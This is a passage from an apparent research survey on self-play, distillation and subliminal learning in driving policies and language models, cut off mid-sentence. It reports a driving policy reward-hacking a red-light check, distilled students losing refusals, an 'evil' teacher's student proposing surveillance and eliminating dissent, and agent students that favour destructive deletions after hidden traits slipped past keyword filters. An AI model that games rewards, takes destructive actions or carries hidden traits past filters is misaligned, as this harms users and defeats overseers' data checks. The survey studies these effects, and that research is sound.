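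*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to build a similar system and shows what can happen when the reward leaves out a convention. The policies were trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and far less experience. They scored between 17 and 30 on the same CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99.

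The reward didn't require cars on a side road to give way at the line where it meets a main road. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters at such lines, and none ended in a collision. But in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way, when the car on the side road should have. Hiding the lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one encounter. The policy had learned its own way of avoiding collisions, which worked because both drivers used it.

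In CARLA, relying on the other driver could leave the policy stuck. It sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but CARLA's car did not make room and the policy could not resolve the standoff, so neither car moved.

Some faults came from reward hacking. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. Most of the others happened because CARLA defines a violation differently from their simulator.

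### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the effect of human data more directly. Their reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with none of Gigaflow's extra terms or randomisation. They trained some policies by self-play alone and others with a KL penalty towards a clone of human drivers. Then they put each policy into recorded traffic, where the other road users repeated exactly what they had done in real life:

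| Human driving used for the anchor | Collisions caused by the policy | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human data cut collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little difference. But the anchored policies left the road slightly more often. An imitation method trained on the full 52-day data set caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

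The anchor also made the policy drive more cautiously. The anchored policy left more room, gave way more often and took 64 steps on average to finish, while the policy trained without the anchor drove fast, squeezed through narrow gaps and finished in 38. As with the robot arms, reinforcement learning favoured speed, and the human data slowed the policy down.

The clones drove much worse than the policies anchored to them. A weak anchor can still help, partly because Cornelisse and colleagues use the reversed form of the KL penalty, which allows actions that the clone never takes.

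The recorded drivers can't react, so they are imperfect stand-ins for people. Policies trained directly against such recordings caused even fewer collisions in this test (0.2% to 0.3%), but they collided with copies of themselves more often than the anchored self-play policies did. As in the cooking experiments, each policy did best with the kind of partner it had trained with.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use human data. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, because policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation losses tie a policy to the recorded drivers and keep it from exploring freely. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human trajectories, but gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists their own rewards, goals and ways of moving, so they vary more than the road users in Gigaflow.

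## Chatbots trained on another model's answers

Self-play needs a score, such as whether a game was won or a crash avoided, and answers to open-ended questions are hard to score. People can write example answers instead, but that is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to send questions to a stronger chatbot and train a weaker one to imitate its answers. The weaker chatbot may pick up the stronger one's tone, confidence and habits of refusing without gaining its knowledge.

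### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

By early 2023, several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported coming close to its quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how close such models really came. They collected nearly 90,000 examples of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations users had posted online. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this data.

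First impressions were good. About 70 crowd workers compared answers from ChatGPT and the students to 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The style had certainly transferred:

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
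| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so it is roughly the best score an imitator could get.

Training on the conversations barely changed factual ability, and sometimes reduced it. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Some of that drop may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match and chatty answers often don't provide one. In one example, the student explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms in ChatGPT's layout and tone, but got everything wrong. Training on more conversations did not improve scores on any of the benchmarks,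 but using a larger base model did.

A narrower data set worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on them raised the same model's score from 20 to 27. Such a small set can't have contained many of the facts in the test, so the model probably got better at retrieving facts that LLaMA had already learned.

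### Copying the working as well as the answer

The 2023 students were trained mostly on finished answers. Since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, many students have also been trained on the long written reasoning that comes before the answer, which can improve their ability considerably. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), training on medical reasoning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions from 78.9% to 86.8%, when the majority answer from 64 attempts was scored.

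That comparison tests the same student on the same questions before and after training, so the training clearly helped. The gain doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because Gudibande and colleagues also saw gains when the training data matched the test, and here both were about medicine. Qwen3 is also a far stronger starting point than LLaMA was.

However, the written reasoning got worse. In the study's main comparison, the share of steps in which a judge model marked errors rose by about 18 percentage points after distillation, even though accuracy improved. Like the maze models that wrote invalid search logs, a student can reach the right answer through steps that don't support it.

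Copying a teacher's habit of checking its work can even lead a student model to abandon a right answer. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) looked at questions that students answered correctly before distillation and incorrectly afterwards. Some students reached the right intermediate answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and then switched to a wrong one. Given the same opening text, the teacher models kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time.

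### Why a well-informed teacher model produces a guesser

Suppose a teacher model answers 1,000 factual questions correctly, and a student model is trained on those answers. The student could already answer 400 of the questions from its own pretraining. Every training example gives a confident answer, and none contains "I don't know". On 1,000 new questions of the same kind, the student will get about 400 right and, apart from lucky guesses, answer the other 600 wrongly in the same confident tone. This is an imitation gap, because the teacher's confidence depended on information that the student lacks.

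A student model can learn to guess even when its teacher model is honest. Suppose the teacher knows the answers to 900 of 1,000 questions and answers "I don't know" to the other 100. The student doesn't know the answers to 600, including those 100, so it sees confident answers to 500 questions that are unfamiliar to it. If it learns to respond to unfamiliar questions in the same proportions, it will abstain on about one in six and guess at the rest. To prevent this, the examples would need "I don't know" as the answer wherever the *student* is ignorant. A human expert writing the answers would cause the same problem.

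Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that models learn a typical response to unfamiliar questions from their fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions, choosing the data so that the answer to an unfamiliar question was always B or C. On familiar test questions, the model still favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

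In the next experiment, the researchers used trivia questions and changed the training answers for unfamiliar ones to "I don't know". The model learned to say this more often as questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, the model no longer said it more often for unfamiliar ones. So whether a model learns when to say "I don't know" depends on which questions are given that answer in training.

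Reinforcement learning offers the same choice through its reward. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed, since a guess could never score lower. When abstaining scored 0, the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. In that case, answering has the higher expected score only if the chance p of being right satisfies 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 60%.

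### Unfamiliar facts can also damage familiar ones

The student's 400 known answers may not be as safe as assumed so far, based on what Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They used Google's PaLM 2 and counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on data sets of equal size, all with true answers but with different shares of unknown facts.

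The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did little harm if training stopped early, but a lot if it continued. At the best stopping point, a copy trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of questions about the facts it had known best, but only 55.8% once it had memorised all its training examples.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling. In a data set where half the facts were unknown, they replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". The results at the best stopping point, recalculated here as shares of all test questions, were:

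| Label on the unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The relabelled model's share of correct answers fell by about 7 points, and its share of wrong answers fell by about 35. That seems better overall for most uses of a chatbot.

The harm also spread to kinds of questions that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation and found that most of the harm had another cause.

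Researchers taught a small Qwen model which country each invented place was in. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", built from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After the model learned 10,000 city-like names, its accuracy on facts it had known fell by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points after it learned 10,000 codes. With a million places, accuracy fell by 39 points for names and at most 4 for codes.

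Both data sets gave the model the same practice at answering questions about unfamiliar things, so a habit of guessing can't explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between similar names. In their simplified account, learning a new fact also shifts the answers to old ones, in proportion to the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two names. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer about Milan towards Greece.

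This doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions the model could answer before training. Learned guessing concerns questions it could never answer. In the earlier example, guessing accounts for the 600 wrong answers, and interference accounts for losses among the 400 right ones.

The harm from training on new facts depends on the mix of new and known facts too. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies with four types of fact, such as birth year and university. When every training example of one type was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts did serious harm if the data contained no known facts of the same type. Adding a few known facts late in training undid much of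 the harm.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 with self-distillation, in which the teacher is a saved earlier copy of the student. This keeps the student close to that copy, as training in *StarCraft II* and Minecraft kept agents close to clones of human players. The student still learned almost all the new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of model-written answers, the method reduced the drop in factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

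### Sounding sure and sounding unsure

Models trained on the output of reasoning models often learn to sound hesitant, which is as uninformative to users as the authoritative tone other models learned from ChatGPT. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Llama and Qwen models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. A judge model scored how decisive the wording was from 0 to 1. On graduate-level science questions, training on R1's reasoning lowered Llama's score from 0.80 to 0.46 and Qwen's from 0.96 to 0.58.

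The student models copied phrases of self-doubt, but their internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 for Llama and from 0.91 to 0.93 for Qwen. This confidence was estimated from token probabilities and the network's internal state.

By contrast, another student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from R1, sounded more decisive than both the full R1 and the ordinary Qwen3 reasoning model of the same size. The student learned from a later release of R1, which may not be the one it was compared with, so the gap between student and teacher is uncertain. Still, the two results together show that reasoning distillation does not always make models hedge more.

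Hedging can also come from flaws in the data. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), some of the training explanations referred to the correct diagnosis, which the student would not be given in use. The output of the student trained on them often went back and forth about what the right answer was supposed to be. Filtering out those explanations made the next student much more assertive, but its confidence was still a poor guide to whether it was right.

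A teacher model that sees the answer has no uncertainty to express, and the student can copy that certainty. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the student itself with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. On science questions, a Qwen3 student's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%, and its average stated confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2%. Zhang and colleagues rightly stress how severe this overconfidence is, but training reduced it from 59 points to 48.

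The remedy changes only the confidence statement. The student attempts each training question several times and learns to state its own success rate instead of the teacher model's near-certainty. Average confidence then fell to 38.2%, about 12 points below accuracy, which stayed at about 50%. With a second training method, confidence was only about 3 points below accuracy.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), however, found that students became better calibrated when they learned from confidence estimates read from the model's own internal state than when they learned from their success rates. Success rates predicted accuracy better, but some of their variation wasn't reflected in the internal state, and the student could only memorise that variation.

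### Refusals after distillation

Whether a student model becomes more or less cautious about harmful requests depends mostly on whether its training data contain refusals. Models trained on ChatGPT's conversations became less toxic as they trained on more of them, and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. Training on harmless questions and helpful answers tends to make a student less cautious.

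Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured this in three small models that already refused most harmful requests. The training data were 15,000 harmless instructions with human-written answers. Some students trained on the human answers alone. Others gave half the weight to the human answers and half to the token probabilities of a larger model from the same family. This is how often each model complied with harmful requests on two tests:

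| Student | Test | Before training | Human answers only | Human answers and teacher model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

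Compliance with harmful requests rose in every row, with or without a teacher model. Using a teacher clearly increased it further only on HarmBench, for Llama and Gemma. Most of the drop in refusals therefore seems to come from the lack of harmful requests in the training data, since without them training never rewards the student for continuing to refuse.

The format of the training examples also mattered. The students in the table trained on examples with the markers that normally separate the user's text from the chatbot's. When trained without those markers, the Gemma student with a teacher model complied with 19.2% of SORRY-Bench requests instead of 51.4%, although every test used the markers. The Llama student trained without them was still much worse on HarmBench than before training, at 29.8%.

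Budathoki and colleagues found a large rise in compliance on SORRY-Bench only when both the Gemma student's input and the teacher model's input had the markers. When only the student's input had them, compliance rose by just 2.3 points. These results don't fit well with their conclusion that the student's format drives the damage.

The reasoning model R1 is a popular teacher but is not very cautious. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it gave unsafe responses in more than 20% of safety tests when it ran without an additional filter, and it rarely refused. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models trained on R1's answers with the models they started from. The six trained models were about 2 points worse at identifying risky content but gave somewhat fewer harmful responses.

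These chatbots' refusals may be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused, even when the alternative first sentences meant nearly the same thing. A Qwen model trained on R1's outputs showed the same pattern. In an OpenAI model, the decision developed more gradually.

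Training on examples of caution can restore it in a student model. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), safety examples written by Qwen3 raised one R1 student's safety score by 25.3% but noticeably weakened its reasoning. Students don't have to copy their teacher's excesses. The teacher model in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student still answered such requests normally.

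### Human-written and model-written prompts at equal size

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) compared instructions that people had typed into chatbots with instructions that a model had made up. The same model answered both sets, whereas the safety comparison above kept the prompts the same and changed the source of the training signal. With 49,052 examples each, a model trained on the human-written instructions scored 6.20 out of 10 on a chat benchmark, and one trained on the model-written instructions scored 5.61. With 200,000 examples each and a different model writing the answers, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

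The same model wrote the answers within each pair, so people contributed only the questions. Their questions probably covered a wider or more realistic range of requests than questions made up by a model. This advantage in coverage doesn't show whether people write better answers.

### A coding agent and its teacher model

A coding agent's style includes the order of its actions, such as whether it reads a file before editing it. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. A classifier that saw only patterns of actions identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance.

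One of the ten, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model fine-tuned on recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept every type of action its teacher used, and the most distinctive habit of both models was to create a file and then immediately run a test. Their action patterns differed by 0.25 on a scale where 0 means identical. This was the smallest difference between any two agents and about half the usual difference.

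Both models ran in the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, which probably makes them more alike. But other Claude models in that scaffold differed from one another by about 0.52, so the scaffold probably doesn't fully explain the similarity. A stronger test would include the same Qwen model before it trained on Claude's recordings.

The student's actions were also less varied, with 0.41 bits less entropy, roughly equivalent to choosing among 25% fewer equally likely actions. Cloning may have strengthened the teacher model's most common behaviors and dropped some of the less common ones.

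The student's successful runs shared 0.204 of the teacher model's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared 0.193. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure might help the student succeed, but this difference is too small to show that. Even a larger difference could arise because easy bugs lead any two agents through the same few steps.

### When rare cases disappear

It may not matter much if a student model's answers cover a slightly narrower range than its teacher's. But the narrowing can build up if the student then writes the training data for the next model, and so on.

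Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model trains on 1,000 answers sampled from the previous one. The chance that the first sample contains no mention of the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If each model reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly, a disease that drops out can never return. The chance that it has vanished is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. The common cold, if it appeared in half the answers, would almost certainly still be mentioned after ten rounds.

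In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and trained each later generation on the previous one's output. Rare content faded and errors accumulated, an effect they called model collapse. Keeping 10% of the original text in every round made the decline much smaller.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers rarely throw away their old data. When they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it, performance did not collapse. For a simple linear model, they proved that error stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow, whereas with replacement it keeps growing. In the example, the real answers that mention the disease would stay in every training set, so mentions of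 it could become rarer but not vanish.

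## Preferences that pass through unrelated data

The chatbots in the last section copied visible features of their teacher models' answers, such as lists and a confident tone. A student can also pick up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues trained models on numbers written by a model that favoured owls, and the students came to favour owls too, an effect the researchers call subliminal learning. Their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, first appeared online in 2025 and then in *Nature* in April 2026.

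### From owls to numbers and back

The experiment has five steps, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, followed closely:

1. Give a model a trait. Usually a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation, tells it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. Fine-tuning can do the same job.
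2. Have this teacher model continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher and never sees the system prompt.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

A control student trains on numbers that the same model generated without the owl prompt, which shows how much training on numbers alone changes the answers.

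Cloud and colleagues' student models named owls more than 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, students of a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, also produced harmful output, even though the filter had removed numbers with negative associations.

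Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a matched control in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They used a system prompt to make the teacher "evil", then trained students on filtered, off-task examples that it wrote. Human judges rated 38.0% of answers to 300 questions unsafe when training used 40,000 examples, compared with 3.3% for the control. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed surveillance and eliminating dissent.

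### Why a shared starting point helps

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. The outline here uses squared error, as Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) do in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*.

Both models start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher's training shifts its weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let h be the outputs that the student will imitate, and let J be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. For a small shift, the teacher's outputs are approximately

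$$h(\theta_0+\Delta_T) \approx h(\theta_0) + J\Delta_T$$

The student is still at θ₀, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by JΔ_T. One small step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves the student by

$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

The matrix JᵀJ is positive semidefinite, which means that multiplying a vector by it never turns the vector to point against its original direction. To see this, take the inner product of the two shifts:

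$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The inputs can be anything, including requests for random numbers. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small step of gradient descent on some loss, the student's step can't raise that loss, to the same approximation.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Its number output is their sum, and its preference for owls increases with the second weight alone. The teacher's training raises the second weight by 0.1, so its number output also rises by 0.1. A student that imitates the number with a learning rate of 0.5 raises both weights by 0.05. Its preference for owls is now stronger, although it trained only on the number.

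The guarantee covers the shift as a whole, so an individual trait can still move in the opposite direction from the teacher's. If the teacher's first weight rises by 0.3 and its second falls by 0.1, the number output rises by 0.2 and the student raises both weights by 0.1. The inner product is positive (0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02), but the student's preference for owls grows while the teacher's shrinks. If the teacher's two changes cancel, the number output stays the same and the student learns nothing.

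The theorem also covers only a small step from a shared start. It doesn't show that the effect survives thousands of steps or how large the effect will be, and it gives no guarantee for two different models. It doesn't directly cover a teacher that has only a system prompt either, because that teacher's weights haven't changed. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that the system prompt acts largely like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Adding a fixed vector is much like changing a few weights, so a version of the same argument may apply to a prompted teacher.

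### Beyond the first step

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens later in training, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned from labelled digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly.

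On 78% of the steps, the update that improved the student's imitation also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed just that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, but the student imitated just as well as before. This is strong evidence that a weak but persistent alignment causes the transfer, at least in a small network.

The effect has limits even there. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakened once the teacher had moved far from the shared start. They also trained teachers to confuse pictures of trousers with pictures of sandals, then had students match only the teachers' outputs for digits. With two standard image networks, the students picked up essentially none of the confusion. As in the example where the two changes cancel out, the teacher's shift left no usable trace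 in the outputs the student copied.

### Replications and failures

Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with three open models and extended it to preferences for actors and politicians, and to training data made of chess moves. Qwen showed a strong effect, Gemma a weaker one and Ministral almost none. The largest change was in politics, where a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. Training on chess opening moves also transferred preferences, though less strongly than training on numbers.

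Qwen students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals *less* often than the control did. The training also disrupted Qwen's answers more generally. Only about half of its replies to the animal questions named an animal as requested, down from 99%.

Llama models have often failed to pick up preferences from prompted teachers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found very little change in two Llama 3 students fine-tuned on a teacher's numbers. Its method could still approximately reconstruct the teacher's system prompt from the same numbers, so they contained information about the preference that fine-tuning largely failed to pass on to the students.

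A bigger dispute concerns LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Its rank sets how many independent directions each addition can use. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they fine-tuned every weight. The effect also depended on context. A student trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

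Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the pattern across ranks to a shared learning rate that was much too low for the smallest ranks. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the smallest worked best. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. LoRA is therefore not necessary for the transfer, but it greatly reduces the data needed. This correction does not affect the separate finding about dependence on context.

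### Teachers and students that are different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the two models need to have in common. They used small Pythia language models, some of which shared the random weights they had before pretraining, or the order of their pretraining data, or neither. For each combination they trained many students with different settings, and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control:

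| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

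All these shares are well above chance, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary. Li and colleagues had concluded from experiments with digits that it is. But transfer between different models was usually very weak, and the strongest cases in Pythia often came after the student had trained so long that its general language ability suffered. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), which paired Qwen, Llama and Gemma, the average effect between different models was always smaller than the effect within one model.

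Tang and colleagues got stronger results between models with on-policy distillation on ordinary text, where preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, the teacher's next-token probabilities include those for animal names, so this signal is not really unrelated to the trait. When they left animal names out of a version of the loss that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, transfer between two sizes of Pythia almost vanished in the direction they tested.

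Tang and colleagues also disagree with Cloud and colleagues about where the signal lies in the numbers. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across a teacher's answers and found that transfer fell sharply, which suggests that order matters. Tang and colleagues drew fresh numbers at random, preserving only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. These random sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Where the signal lies may therefore differ from model to model.

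### Neighbouring traits and more data

The student often picks up a trait that only roughly matches the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals or cities to favour and measured how the student's probability for all 30 changed. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability for "green" by a larger factor than for "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, often one from the same group, such as a similar colour.

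That figure makes transfer look less precise than it was. If the 30 gains had been in random order, a trait other than the teacher's would have gained the most about 97% of the time. The teacher's own trait gained the most in roughly a quarter of cases, about seven times the rate expected by chance.

More data can make the student's preference match the teacher's more reliably. Dong and colleagues gave each of 16 teachers a favourite animal and compared the students' gains in preference for each animal with those of controls. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's favourite gained more than every other animal in only 2 of the 16 cases, and a teacher that favoured tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's favourite gained the most in 14 cases.

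The number of different examples seems to matter most. Dong and colleagues kept training at 60,000 total examples and varied how many were unique, and the effect grew with the number of unique examples. Feng and colleagues similarly found that higher-rank students trained on 10,000 sequences repeated 40 times still ended up with a weaker preference than students that had seen 25,800 different sequences twice. Unsafe answers from students of the "evil" teacher also rose with the amount of data, from 11.7% at 10,000 examples to 25.3% at 20,000 and 38.0% at 40,000. A small trial run could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

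### Loving owls and hating owls

In nearly all of these experiments, the teacher had a preference for something, so a student that named it more often might have acquired the preference or only a focus on that thing. To distinguish these possibilities, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, added teachers with an aversion to the thing and teachers with only a focus on it. They used a Qwen model that handles both text and images, and trained its students only on numbers.

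They measured how far each student's internal representation of unrelated pictures, such as clouds, moved towards its representation of the trait. For owls and the colour crimson, the movement was similar whether the teacher loved the thing, hated it or just thought about it. They also used the students as the text-reading part of an image generator. With prompts such as "An animal I love", students of cat-loving teachers raised the share of cat pictures by 16.5 percentage points, and students of cat-hating teachers raised it by 7.8.

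In text, the result depended on the trait:

| Trait named as a favourite | Student of a loving teacher | Student of a hating teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 42% | 39% |
| Owl | 9% | 0% |
| Crimson | 65% | 3% |

A teacher that hated cats made its students more likely to name a cat as an animal they loved than the original model, which did so 8% of the time. With crimson, however, the teacher's attitude clearly did pass to the student. The prompts may partly explain why loving and hating teachers had similar effects, since even the hating teachers were told to constantly think about what they hated. Even so, "preference" is too strong a word for some of what subliminal learning transfers.

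### What the optimiser remembers

In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) studied what happens after the student stops seeing the teacher's data. Most training programs keep momentum, a running average of recent gradients that helps determine the next weight update. Xu trained one copy of a small Qwen model on numbers from an owl-loving teacher and another on neutral numbers, then copied only the momentum from the first run into the second. This did not immediately change the second model's outputs. But as training continued on other data, the model's weights and internal activations drifted away from those of a neutral run without the copied momentum.

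Later training also determined whether the stored difference raised or lowered the preference for owls. When Xu continued the same pair of runs in three specially designed ways, the effect was about −0.66, 0.01 and +0.66 on a log-likelihood scale. With ordinary training data in random orders, the effect was positive in 29 of 42 continuations and negative in 13.

Momentum can't be the whole explanation, because both Tang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues produced subliminal learning with plain gradient descent, without momentum. Xu also found that plain gradient descent puts the signal directly into the weights. The owl experiments show that a trait measured just after distillation may later weaken or reverse, but their continuations were very short, mostly eight updates, so they don't show what would remain after much more training.

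### Agents that learn to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a preference that, unlike a fondness for owls, could do damage. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something, such as a spammer's account. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or producing reports. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "delete", "clean" and "trash". They then trained a student Llama model on the remaining plans.

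The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the agent could delete an item or do something reversible, such as archiving it. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Some of that increase has nothing to do with the teacher's preference. The teacher wrote plans of about ten words with a single action, while the original model wrote about 65 words and used several tools. A student that learns to commit to one action immediately will sometimes pick a destructive one. Dang and colleagues therefore trained one control student on plans from a teacher of random harmless tasks. Another control's teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, with every deletion replaced by a reversible action. They also ran a version in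 which the agent could investigate first and its actions took effect in a simulated system:

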